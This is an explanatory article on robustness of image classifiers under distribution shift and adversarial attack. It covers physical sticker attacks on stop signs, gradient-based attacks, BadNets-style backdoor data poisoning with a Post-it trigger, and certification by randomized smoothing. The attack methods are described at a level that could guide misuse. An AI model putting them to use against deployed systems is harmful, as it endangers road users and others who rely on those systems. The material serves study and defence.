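# Robustness to distribution shift and security against adversarial attacks in machine learning

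## How does a changed environment differ from an attacker?

A machine learning model is a function that a computer fits to examples, rather than a set of rules that a programmer writes. An image classifier, for instance, takes the pixels of a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. Its developers collect correctly labeled photographs, called the training set. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its labels match the correct ones as closely as possible. The classifier works on later photographs only to the extent that they resemble those in the training set.

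The data a model meets in use can stop resembling its training data because the world changes, or because someone who wants the model to err tampers with its inputs or its training set. Researchers study changes in the world as distribution shift and tampering as adversarial machine learning. Both groups call a model that keeps performing well "robust", which has caused some confusion. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, noted that many papers used the word without qualification to mean only resistance to attackers. Whether protection against a changing world also protects against an attacker depends on what each kind of failure is.

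### One sign reader, three failures

Bad weather changes the environment for a program that reads road signs from a car's camera. In *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions*, Temel, Chen and AlRegib (2019) used video-effects software to add rain, snow, haze and nine other conditions, at five strengths, to 49 video clips of Belgian roads. They then ran the two best detectors from a 2017 competition on the results. Rain, haze and snow cut detection performance by between 48.2% and 74.5%. Even in clear scenes, the detectors found only 18% of the signs on average. The training clips contained the same simulated weather, so the drop reflects how hard the conditions were as well as how unfamiliar. Unlike an attacker, the researchers did not tailor the changes to the detectors.

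An attacker might alter the sign deliberately. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier for 17 common American signs that scored 91% on ordinary test images. They used full knowledge of its weights to compute a pattern of black and white stickers for a real stop sign. The classifier labelled the altered sign "Speed Limit 45" in 100% of the photographs taken from fixed positions and in 84.8% of the video frames sampled from a moving car. It labelled the same sign correctly every time without the stickers. The researchers cropped each image by hand; when they cropped roughly at random, the attack's success rate fell to about 70%.

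In a third case, the sign reader is faulty from the start. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) took a set of 8,612 images of American signs and added copies of some images with a small picture, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of the sign. They relabelled the marked stop signs as speed limits. Models trained on this mixture labelled more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed limits. Their average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a model trained without tampering, so a buyer who tested one on ordinary photographs would have had little reason to reject it. The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the model labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence.

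A changed environment and an attacker can produce inputs that look alike. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) describes speed-limit signs printed with damage that resembles natural ageing. The researchers selected the damage to mislead a classifier, and it did so in photographs from various distances and angles. Rain and rust can produce a similar-looking sign, but nobody chooses that damage to cause a mistake. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example by its origin, as an input that an attacker has intentionally designed to make a model err, whether or not it looks odd or started as a normal image.

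### Error under a shifted distribution

The training data come from a probability distribution $p$. Each draw from $p$ is a pair $(x, y)$, an image and its correct label. Developers want a model with a low expected error over all of $p$ (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*). They have only a finite sample, so they minimise the average error on that sample and then test the model on other draws from $p$ that they held out. A good score on this test is evidence only about the model's error on $p$.

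In use, the data come from a distribution $q$ that may differ from $p$. The difference is a distribution shift if nobody chose it to defeat the model. One form, *natural shift*, occurs in unmodified real data, for example when a new camera replaces the old one or a car crosses a border. Another is a *corruption*, a synthetic change such as noise, blur or computer-generated fog that researchers apply without regard to the model. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C, a widely used corruption test, by applying 15 corruptions at five strengths to photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection.

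A shift can also break a correlation the model relies on. A *spurious feature* accompanies the right answer in the training data but may not elsewhere. For example, if nearly every stop sign in the training photographs stands in front of trees, a model may learn to use the trees to recognise the sign. Temel and colleagues measured something close to this when they removed colour from their videos. One of their two detectors stopped finding signs altogether, while the other's scores changed by no more than 10%. Colour does help identify road signs, so it is not strictly spurious, but the failure has the same mechanism.

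Environmental failures also occur in cars already on the road. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary by the US road-safety regulator, covers nine crashes, one fatal, of Tesla cars using the company's camera-based driver-assistance system in conditions such as glare. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system did not detect the impaired visibility, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. These failures involved no attacker, and they concern the whole driving system, of which sign reading is a small part.

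For a model $f$, the quantity of interest under shift is the expected error on $q$:

$$R_q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y\}\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the model's label is wrong and 0 when it is right, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over draws from $q$. The result is the model's error rate on images from the new environment. *Shift robustness* means keeping this rate low. Hendrycks and Dietterich likewise measure robustness to corruptions by averaging over a set of corruptions meant to approximate those that occur in real life.

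$R_q$ is an average, so it gives little weight to rare failures. A model that misclassifies one foggy sign in a hundred has an error of 1%, even if anyone who studies the model can work out which sign it will get wrong.

### Error at the worst point within a budget

An attacker who can alter inputs has no reason to settle for the average. The usual way to make this precise is to allow the attacker to add a change $\delta$ to each image, provided that its size, in some stated measure, does not exceed a limit $\varepsilon$, the *perturbation budget*:

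$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(f,\varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\Big]$$

This error is how often the model is wrong when each ordinary image is changed in the worst way the budget allows. The bars around $\delta$ denote a norm, which measures the size of the change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. *Adversarial robustness* is one minus this error, so a figure for it means little without the norm and the budget.

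The maximum is inside the average, so each image gets its own worst change. When Hendrycks and Dietterich contrast this quantity with their own, they write the worst case outside the average. Read literally, their version describes a single change applied to all images. An attacker limited to that is weaker than one who can choose a different change for each image.

A model's average error over random changes can be far lower than its worst-case error. Suppose that, for every sign, one in a thousand of the permitted changes produces a wrong label. A change picked at random then causes an error 0.1% of the time, while an attacker who can find the bad one causes an error every time. If $q$ arises from $p$ by moving each image no further than $\varepsilon$ without changing its correct label, then $R_q(f)\le R_{\mathrm{adv}}(f,\varepsilon)$, because no permitted change does more harm than the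 worst one. This inequality does not apply to shifts such as thick fog, which alter pixels by far more than the budgets in common use. Inferring resistance to attack from resistance to random change requires further assumptions about the geometry of the model's errors.

Attackers find harmful changes to an image with the same calculus that developers use to train a model. During training, a computer calculates how fast the loss, a smooth measure of error, changes with each weight, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. These rates of change make up the gradient. The attacker holds the weights fixed, calculates how fast the loss changes with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, describes a version of this attack that takes a single step and a stronger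 one, projected gradient descent, that takes many steps and returns the image to the permitted range after each. Eykholt and colleagues extended the idea so that one set of stickers would work across many distances and angles. An attacker who lacks the weights can search on a substitute model and try the result on the real target.

A model may still be vulnerable when a search for adversarial examples fails, because a better search may succeed. Measured adversarial robustness is therefore an upper limit on the true figure. Guaranteeing robustness requires a *certificate*, a proof that no change within the attacker's budget can alter a particular prediction.

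*Adversarial training* turns the search into a defence. In place of the ordinary training goal, developers solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss. In practice the training procedure attacks the current model, trains it on the altered images with their correct labels, attacks the updated model again, and so on. The repetition is essential, since changes that defeat an early version may do nothing to a later one. It is also costly, and Vassilev and colleagues note that the resulting models usually lose some accuracy on unaltered data.

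### Harm through the training set

In both formulas so far the model $f$ is finished before anything happens to its inputs. *Data poisoning* comes earlier: the attacker adds or alters training examples in order to change how the resulting model behaves. Let $S$ be the clean training set, and let $A$ be the training procedure, so that $A(S)$ is the model it produces. If the attacker can change at most $k$ examples, the quantity to bound is

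$$R_{\mathrm{poison}}(A,S,k) = \max_{S'\,:\,d(S,S')\le k}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\big[g(A(S'),x,y)\big]$$

Here $d(S,S')$ counts the examples in which the two sets differ, and $g$ scores whether the model does what the attacker wants. The full expression measures how often the model does so when the attacker chooses the most effective training set within reach.

The choice of $g$ depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker who wants to ruin the model sets $g$ to 1 whenever the model errs on ordinary data. An attacker who wants a *backdoor*, behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, sets $g$ to 1 when the model gives the chosen wrong label to an image with the trigger added. Gu and colleagues also require accuracy on clean data to stay above the level at which a buyer would reject the model. They assume a stronger attacker than the formula allows, a contractor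 who runs the entire training process. Even so, the method they describe for the sign backdoor works by adding images with false labels. In a companion experiment on handwritten digits, the attack still succeeded when marked images made up 10% of the training set.

A backdoor also differs from an adversarial example in what the attacker must control. According to Vassilev and colleagues, a backdoor attack requires access to the training data and, later, to the input, where the trigger must appear. But the attacker can choose almost any trigger, whereas the stickers used by Eykholt and colleagues had to exploit weaknesses the classifier already had. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if defences against adversarial examples improved, because neural networks are meant to respond to features such as a particular mark in an image.

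### From spam filters to the open web

Evasion and poisoning attacks are both older than modern deep learning. At a conference on spam in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that one learned filter could find words that, when added to a spam message, would get it past another filter. Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues analysed such evasion of simple filters in the same year. Researchers demonstrated poisoning in 2006 against software that generates signatures for computer worms, and in 2008 against spam filters. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues, and independently Battista Biggio and colleagues, used gradients to find inputs that models would misclassify. Szegedy's group found that changes too small for a person to notice could alter the label a deep network gave an image, and named such inputs adversarial examples. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the search to a single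 step, which made it fast enough to use during training. Developers now train large models on text and images gathered from the open web. Strangers write part of that training data, so an attacker may be able to poison it without breaking into any system.

### Accuracy, resistance and security

The formulas don't establish whether anyone would attack in the way they describe. That depends on the *threat model*, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and who moves first. Gilmer and colleagues criticize much of the work on small perturbations for never identifying an attacker who would have to keep changes small. Their example is someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automated copyright filter. Viewers will accept cropping or a filmed television screen as long as they can follow the fight, so the pirate doesn't need to keep the pixel changes barely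 visible.

Evidence from real attacks supports the complaint. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using gradient search. Blur is also a standard corruption, so the same alteration can count as a distribution shift or an attack, depending on who applied it and why.

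The claims "the model is accurate", "the model resists this attack" and "the system is secure" therefore need separate evidence. A test on ordinary or shifted data can establish average accuracy, but the 91% accuracy of Eykholt and colleagues' classifier did not reveal its weakness to stickers, and the backdoored sign classifiers' scores on clean images did not reveal that a Post-it would trigger the backdoor. A low $R_{\mathrm{adv}}$ or $R_{\mathrm{poison}}$ supports a claim of resistance to the stated kind of attack within the stated budget. Security is a property of the whole system under a realistic threat model. For example, a vandal who wants cars to miss a stop sign can remove it, and no improvement to the classifier will help.

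The surrounding system can also be harder to defeat than the model inside it. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 2 succeeded, both reliably. That is a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Many attacks probably failed partly because these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed whenever the car might detect it, while an attack that makes a false sign appear needs to succeed only once. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to include this memory, some hiding attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even with full knowledge of the model. Their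 road tests covered only hiding attacks prepared on publicly available models, so the 6.67% applies only to attackers who want to hide signs and have no access to the car's own software.

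## When does robustness to random change imply robustness to attack?

Inferring a model's resistance to attack from its errors under random noise requires knowing the shape of the region in which it errs. For a linear classifier, that shape is simple enough that the distance to the nearest error follows exactly from the error rate. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) starts from this case and argues that errors under small adversarial changes and errors on noisy images are signs of the same weakness. Part of the argument is a theorem that holds for any model, but the rest depends on measurements of particular networks, and those have exceptions.

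### The linear case

A linear classifier with two labels multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and picks a label according to whether the total exceeds a threshold. The images whose total equals the threshold form a flat surface, the decision boundary. Suppose the classifier correctly labels a clean image $x_0$ at distance $d$ from this boundary. Gaussian noise adds to each pixel value an independent random amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the noise leaves the correct label unchanged, the classifier mislabels every noisy image on the other side of the boundary from $x_0$.

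Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. That part is a weighted sum of independent normal draws, and it is itself normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the image has. The error rate $\mu$ under noise is therefore

$$\mu = \mathbb{P}(\sigma Z > d) = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable and $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that it falls below $t$. Solving for the distance gives

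$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

The inverse function $\Phi^{-1}$ is negative for any error rate below one half, so the distance comes out positive.

Ford and colleagues give an example with $\sigma = 0.1$, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and an error rate of 1%. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about $-2.33$, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image. The noise has $n$ components whose squares average $\sigma^2$, so its length is close to $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy version is 5.54 away from the original. A model that withstands 99% of random changes of this length thus has an error more than 20 times closer to the original.

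This effect depends on the high number of dimensions. In three dimensions, typical noise would have a length of only 0.17, and the nearest error, at 0.23, would be further away than most noisy points. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all the noisy images lie close to a sphere of radius 5.54 around the clean one, and the flat boundary cuts off a cap that holds 1% of them. On an ordinary globe, a cap with 1% of the surface begins 98% of the way from the centre to the pole. On the high-dimensional sphere it begins only 4% of the way out, because almost the whole surface lies near the equator, whichever direction one takes as the pole. A random change spreads its length over thousands of directions and moves the image only about 0.1 towards the boundary, whereas an attacker puts the whole change into that one direction.

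The gap widens with image size. In his slides *The Robustness Problem*, Gilmer gives an example at the scale of ImageNet photographs, where a 1% error rate on random changes of length 79 implies an adversarial example at a distance of 0.5. This agrees with the formula for images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours.

The same formula gives the accuracy under noise that a linear model would need to resist attack. For the nearest error to be 0.5 away instead of 0.23 at the same noise level, the error rate must fall from one in a hundred to about three in ten million. A test on a few thousand noisy images could not confirm such a low rate. Ford and colleagues calculate that even under very heavy noise, with $\sigma = 0.6$, the error rate must be below $10^{-15}$ before the nearest error is more than 5 away. For a linear model, then, robustness to random change implies robustness to attack only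 when the error rate under noise is practically zero.

### What holds for any model

Neural networks are not linear, and their errors could in principle form a region of any shape. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which the mathematician Christer Borell published in 1975, covers all shapes at once. Let $E$ be any set of points, such as all the inputs on which a given model errs, and let $\mu$ be the probability that a noisy copy of $x_0$ falls in $E$. The inequality gives a lower limit on the share of noisy copies that lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the set:

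$$\mathbb{P}\big[d(x,E)\le\epsilon\big] \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right), \qquad x\sim\mathcal{N}(x_0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Setting $\epsilon = -\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ makes the right-hand side $\Phi(0)$, which is one half. So if $\mu$ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, the same expression as before. Equality holds when the errors fill a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. The inequality's name comes from the fact that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all plane figures with a given area. Similarly, of all sets with a given probability under Gaussian noise, a half-space gains the least probability when extended by $\epsilon$ in every direction.

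In the example, for any model that errs on 1% of noisy copies, at least half of the copies are within a distance of 0.23 of an input the model gets wrong. A different architecture or training method can avoid this only by lowering the error rate.

The inequality applies to noisy images, but the adversarial examples that worry people start from clean ones. Suppose a model labels everything within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 image correctly and everything beyond that distance wrongly. At $\sigma = 0.1$, about 1% of noisy copies would fall outside this ball. The length of the noise varies little, so most of the other copies would be within 0.2 of the ball's edge, as the inequality requires. The clean image, however, would be 5.71 from the nearest error, about 25 times the distance in the linear case. Extending the result to clean images therefore requires evidence about the shape of real networks'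 error regions, which no theorem about noise provides.

A low error rate does not rule out adversarial examples either. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) places the work of Ford and colleagues among several results that derive adversarial examples from ordinary errors. It contrasts these with a result that applies even to classifiers that make no errors on ordinary test data. In that result, some mistakes are unavoidable because slightly altered members of different classes overlap.

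### How closely networks follow the linear formula

To find out what shape the errors have, Ford and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then used projected gradient descent, the many-step gradient attack, to search for the error nearest to the clean image. Most results lay close to the linear prediction, both for ordinary networks and for networks trained on noisy images. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed from it the most, with errors further away than its performance on noisy images predicted.

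The researchers also applied the attack to noisy images. On these images, all five networks came close to the isoperimetric limit, meaning they were nearly as robust as any model with the same accuracy under noise could be. Adversarial training had increased the distance to the nearest error mainly by reducing errors under noise.

The agreement holds for typical images, since each plotted point was a median over 50 of them, but single images can deviate a good deal. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, noise at $\sigma = 0.08$ produced the label "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, from which the formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack allowed to produce any wrong label found an error at 0.024, where the network labeled the image an indri, a kind of lemur. Evidently, the frequency with which noise produces one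 wrong label is a poor guide to the distance to another.

More recent measurements support the view that decision boundaries are broad and fairly smooth. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on through 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly over these directions, and the boundary usually stayed close in between them too. Nearby errors therefore fill large connected regions, as they would with a half-space, rather than isolated pockets.

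The boundaries are still not flat. Paiton and colleagues found that they bend both towards and away from the image at every point measured, and bend more in the directions an attack finds than in random ones. Adversarial training moved the boundaries farther from the image and made them flatter. This is compatible with the earlier finding that the adversarially trained network fits the linear formula worst, because the two studies measured different things. Curvature describes a small neighbourhood of a boundary point, whereas the error rate under noise depends on how the network behaves several units away from the image, where the noisy copies lie.

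Gilmer concluded from the linear relationship that adversarial examples are unsurprising, since any model that makes errors has one nearest to a given input. On this view, researchers should study robustness to distribution shift instead of defending against the nearest error. The explanation fits the measurements well, but the advice on defence is less convincing. An attacker needs only one error within reach, and the formula shows that large gains in average accuracy can leave the nearest error almost as close as before.

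### What noise training and adversarial training achieve

If the two kinds of robustness are linked, training for one should help with the other. Ford and colleagues compared adversarial training with noise training, which adds fresh Gaussian noise to the training images each time they are used. Noise training made networks only moderately harder to attack, and adversarial training worked better. The gain from noise training was limited partly because the networks still made many errors on noisy test images. A CIFAR-10 network trained at $\sigma = 0.15$ classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. For an error rate of 22.5%, the linear formula gives a distance of about 0.11 to the nearest error.

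In the other direction, adversarial training greatly improved accuracy on images corrupted by noise and blur but reduced it on some other corruptions. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, that Ford and colleagues report on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The noise-trained network is the one trained with $\sigma$ up to 0.1.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise training |
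|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise, average of five strengths | 62.8 | 81.8 | 91.1 |
| Glass blur, average of five strengths | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Fog, severest strength | 76.6 | 44.2 | 38.0 |
| Contrast, severest strength | 85.7 | 55.3 | 19.4 |
| Average over all corruptions | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |

Both methods improve the average in the last row, but the average hides a large drop in accuracy at the severest contrast corruption, from 85.7% to 55.3% after adversarial training and to 19.4% after noise training. Fog and contrast changes do not resemble Gaussian noise, and the geometric argument gives no guarantee about them.

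Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, traced the pattern to spatial frequency. High frequencies in an image are its fine detail, and low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness. Natural photographs contain little fine detail, so random noise alters it by a large proportion, while fog and reduced contrast mostly alter the gradual changes. When the researchers added patterns of a single frequency to test images, the ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Both special training methods made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies and somewhat more sensitive to the lowest ones. The networks had apparently learned to ignore fine detail and rely on the rest of the image.

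The same researchers found a limit to this explanation. They trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as the fog corruption. They expected it to perform better in fog, but its accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74% to 46%. Robustness to random noise did not carry over even to a structured change with the same mix of frequencies. A varied set of image transformations, which other researchers had chosen for accuracy on clean images, worked better, raising average accuracy on corrupted images from 77% to 86%.

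Small differences in how researchers prepare noisy images can also change the measured accuracy. Ford and colleagues found that a noise-trained ImageNet network was 57% accurate on images with the heaviest Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was only 10% on the published version of the same test, which stores the images as compressed JPEG files. The compression changed the noise in ways that people can hardly see.

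The clearest exception to the link is a network adversarially trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It was robust to small changes to each pixel but less accurate under noise than an ordinary network. At $\sigma = 0.3$, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. On digits with randomly blackened pixels, the figures were 27.5% and 81.4%. The adversarially trained network appears to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes changes too small to cross the threshold but not larger ones. The resulting decision boundary is far from flat, so the linear formula does not apply to it.

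Noise tests are nonetheless useful for checking defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, which had seemed to work only because they made gradients useless to the attack. None of them improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. A noise test is easy to run and does not depend on an attacker's skill, so a defence that does not reduce errors under noise is suspect. Failing the test does not prove that a defence is useless, however, because the MNIST network did resist the small changes it was trained against.

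### From accuracy under noise to a certificate

All of this leaves accuracy under noise as a clue to how an existing network responds to attack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned it into a guarantee by building a new classifier from the old one. Given an image $x$, the new classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of it, runs the original classifier $f$ on each, and returns the most common label. Formally,

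$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose there are two labels and $f$ gives label A to a share $p$ of the noisy copies, with $p$ above one half. Then $g$ returns A for every image within an $\ell_2$ distance of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is about 0.58.

The proof asks how badly $f$ could behave after an attacker shifts the image by some $\delta$. The shift moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. All that is known about $f$ is that it gives a label other than A to a share $1-p$ of the original cloud. The worst possible $f$ would place these other labels where they cover as much as possible of the shifted cloud, so it would choose the points that are most probable under the shifted noise relative to the original noise. For Gaussian noise this ratio depends only on how far a point lies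 in the direction of $\delta$, and it grows with that distance. The worst $f$ therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, and it gives label A to the following share of the shifted cloud:

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

This exceeds one half exactly when $\|\delta\|_2$ is smaller than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Any other $f$ gives A at least as large a share, so A keeps its majority within that radius. With more than two labels, the radius becomes $\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of the most common label and the runner-up.

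The formula is the same as for the linear classifier, with accuracy in place of error, but in smoothing a linear $f$ is the worst case the proof must cover. In the isoperimetric inequality, errors that fill a half-space are the best case, because they keep noisy images as far from error as the error rate allows. Cohen and colleagues also showed that it is impossible to certify a larger radius from $p$ and $\sigma$ alone.

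Smoothing is thus one case in which robustness to random change implies robustness to attack. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes it as converting class separation under noise into a deterministic guarantee for any classifier. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier $g$. The original network $f$ may still misclassify an image within the radius, but $g$ classifies it correctly because $f$'s most common prediction on noisy copies of that image is correct.

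High accuracy under noise remains the hard part, and ordinary networks lack it. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy drops sharply if the original network was trained only on clean images. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. On ImageNet, their network for $\sigma = 0.25$ classified 67% of test images correctly, and 49% were both classified correctly and certified against any change with an $\ell_2$ length below 0.5. Certifying a radius of 2 required heavier noise, with 57% ordinary accuracy and 19% certified accuracy. By comparison, an ordinary network of the same design scored 76% on clean images in tests by Yin and colleagues.

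The procedure is also slow. Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower limit for it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph, and they accepted a 0.1% chance that a certified radius was wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026), which seeks certificates without sampling, cites both the computation time and the chance of error as reasons not to rely on smoothing where a guarantee must be absolute.

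### What the certificate leaves out

A radius of 0.58 is small. It allows an attacker to change a single pixel value by 148 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by the same amount, less than half a step on that scale. A sticker that turns 100 white pixels black has an $\ell_2$ length of about 17, roughly 30 times the certified radius. Rotating a photograph slightly or moving it sideways can also produce a large $\ell_2$ change. The certificate does not cover changes this large, so an attack that uses them may or may not succeed.

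The certificate does not show that the label is right either. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that it measures the distance to the nearest image with a different label, whether or not the current label is correct. Researchers who certify a test set know the correct answers, so they can count only the images that are both correctly labelled and certified. This check isn't possible for a deployed model, which receives images of unknown origin. If an attacker has already pushed an image of a stop sign well inside the region labelled "speed limit", the procedure can certify that nearby images get that label too. In the paper's extreme example, a classifier returns the same label with the same probability for every input, and smoothing certifies all its predictions even though most are wrong.

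They add that certificates can help an attacker who can see them, because the certified radius shows where not to search. They therefore recommend giving only trusted users access to certificates.

An attacker may also be satisfied if the classifier gives no answer. For everyday predictions, Cohen and colleagues used far fewer noisy copies and had the classifier abstain when the vote was close. With 100 copies, it abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. An attacker can make it abstain much more often, even inside the certified radius, by moving an image to where the vote is nearly tied. Whether that matters depends on what the surrounding system does when it gets no label.

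The guarantee also assumes that the attacker changes only the certified input, and only after the model is trained. It does not rule out a backdoor, because if the classifier was poisoned, smoothing certifies predictions that the poisoning may have already altered. For models that take both images and text, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies robustness only to changes in the image and leaves changes to the text for future work.

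### Choosing which distributions to guard against

Gaussian noise is one distribution among many that a model might meet. Distributionally robust optimisation, a branch of optimisation theory, replaces the single distribution with a whole set of them, $\mathcal{Q}$, and trains the model for the worst member:

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta)\big]$$

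If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the training distribution $p$, this is ordinary training. Distribution shift and attack both correspond to larger sets, and they differ in which distributions those sets contain.

One way to define the set is by transport distance, also known as Wasserstein distance. It treats a distribution as a pile of examples and measures how far one must move them to turn one pile into another. In the strictest version, no example may move further than $\varepsilon$, and labels stay fixed. The worst distribution in this set is easy to describe, since each image simply moves to its own worst point:

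$$\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(Q,p)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big]$$

The right-hand side is the goal of adversarial training. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) therefore treats adversarial training as a special case of this framework. It also describes objectives between the average and the worst case, where the developer sets a tolerance for harmful changes. The objective is the same as in adversarial training when the tolerance is zero, and becomes that of ordinary training as the tolerance approaches one.

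Other versions limit the average movement instead. The same total then allows one image in a hundred to move $100\varepsilon$ while the rest stay put. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, worked with sets of this kind. In place of a fixed limit they charged the attacker a price for movement, so that the training procedure looks for the altered example $z$ that maximises

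$$\mathcal{L}(z;\theta)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)$$

where $c$ is the cost of moving from the original $z_0$ and $\gamma$ is the price. If the loss changes smoothly with the input and the price is high enough, this expression has a single peak, and gradient steps reliably find it. Ordinary adversarial training has no such assurance, because its search may stop at a change that is not the worst. The method also yields an upper limit on the average loss over every distribution within a given transport distance.

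The high penalty limits how far the attacker moves images, so the theory covers only small to moderate changes. In tests on MNIST, the method of Sinha and colleagues matched or beat other forms of adversarial training against changes too small to notice, but did worse against large ones. Sinha and colleagues also warn that the general limit may be too loose for security-critical applications.

Researchers who work on spurious features choose a different set. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) divides the training data into known groups and lets $\mathcal{Q}$ contain every mixture of them. The worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so training minimises the loss on that group. The paper's Waterbirds test uses photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, with most water birds on water and most land birds on land.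 Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land. An ordinary network classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average but only 60.0% of those in its worst group.

At first, the new objective helped little on a second task, recognising hair colour, where accuracy on the worst group stayed at 41.1%. Large networks can fit every training image perfectly, which leaves no loss on the worst training group for the objective to reduce. Stopping training early or penalising large weights prevented this perfect fit. With early stopping, accuracy on the worst group rose to 86.0% for birds and 88.3% for hair colour, while average accuracy fell by about three to four percentage points.

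These gains give no protection against small adversarial changes. A new mixture of groups contains the same kinds of photographs in different proportions, so it does not include images with computed perturbations. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) makes the same point about f-divergence sets, a common family based on ratios of probabilities. An f-divergence set built around finite training data can only reweight the existing examples, whereas a transport set also admits new ones.

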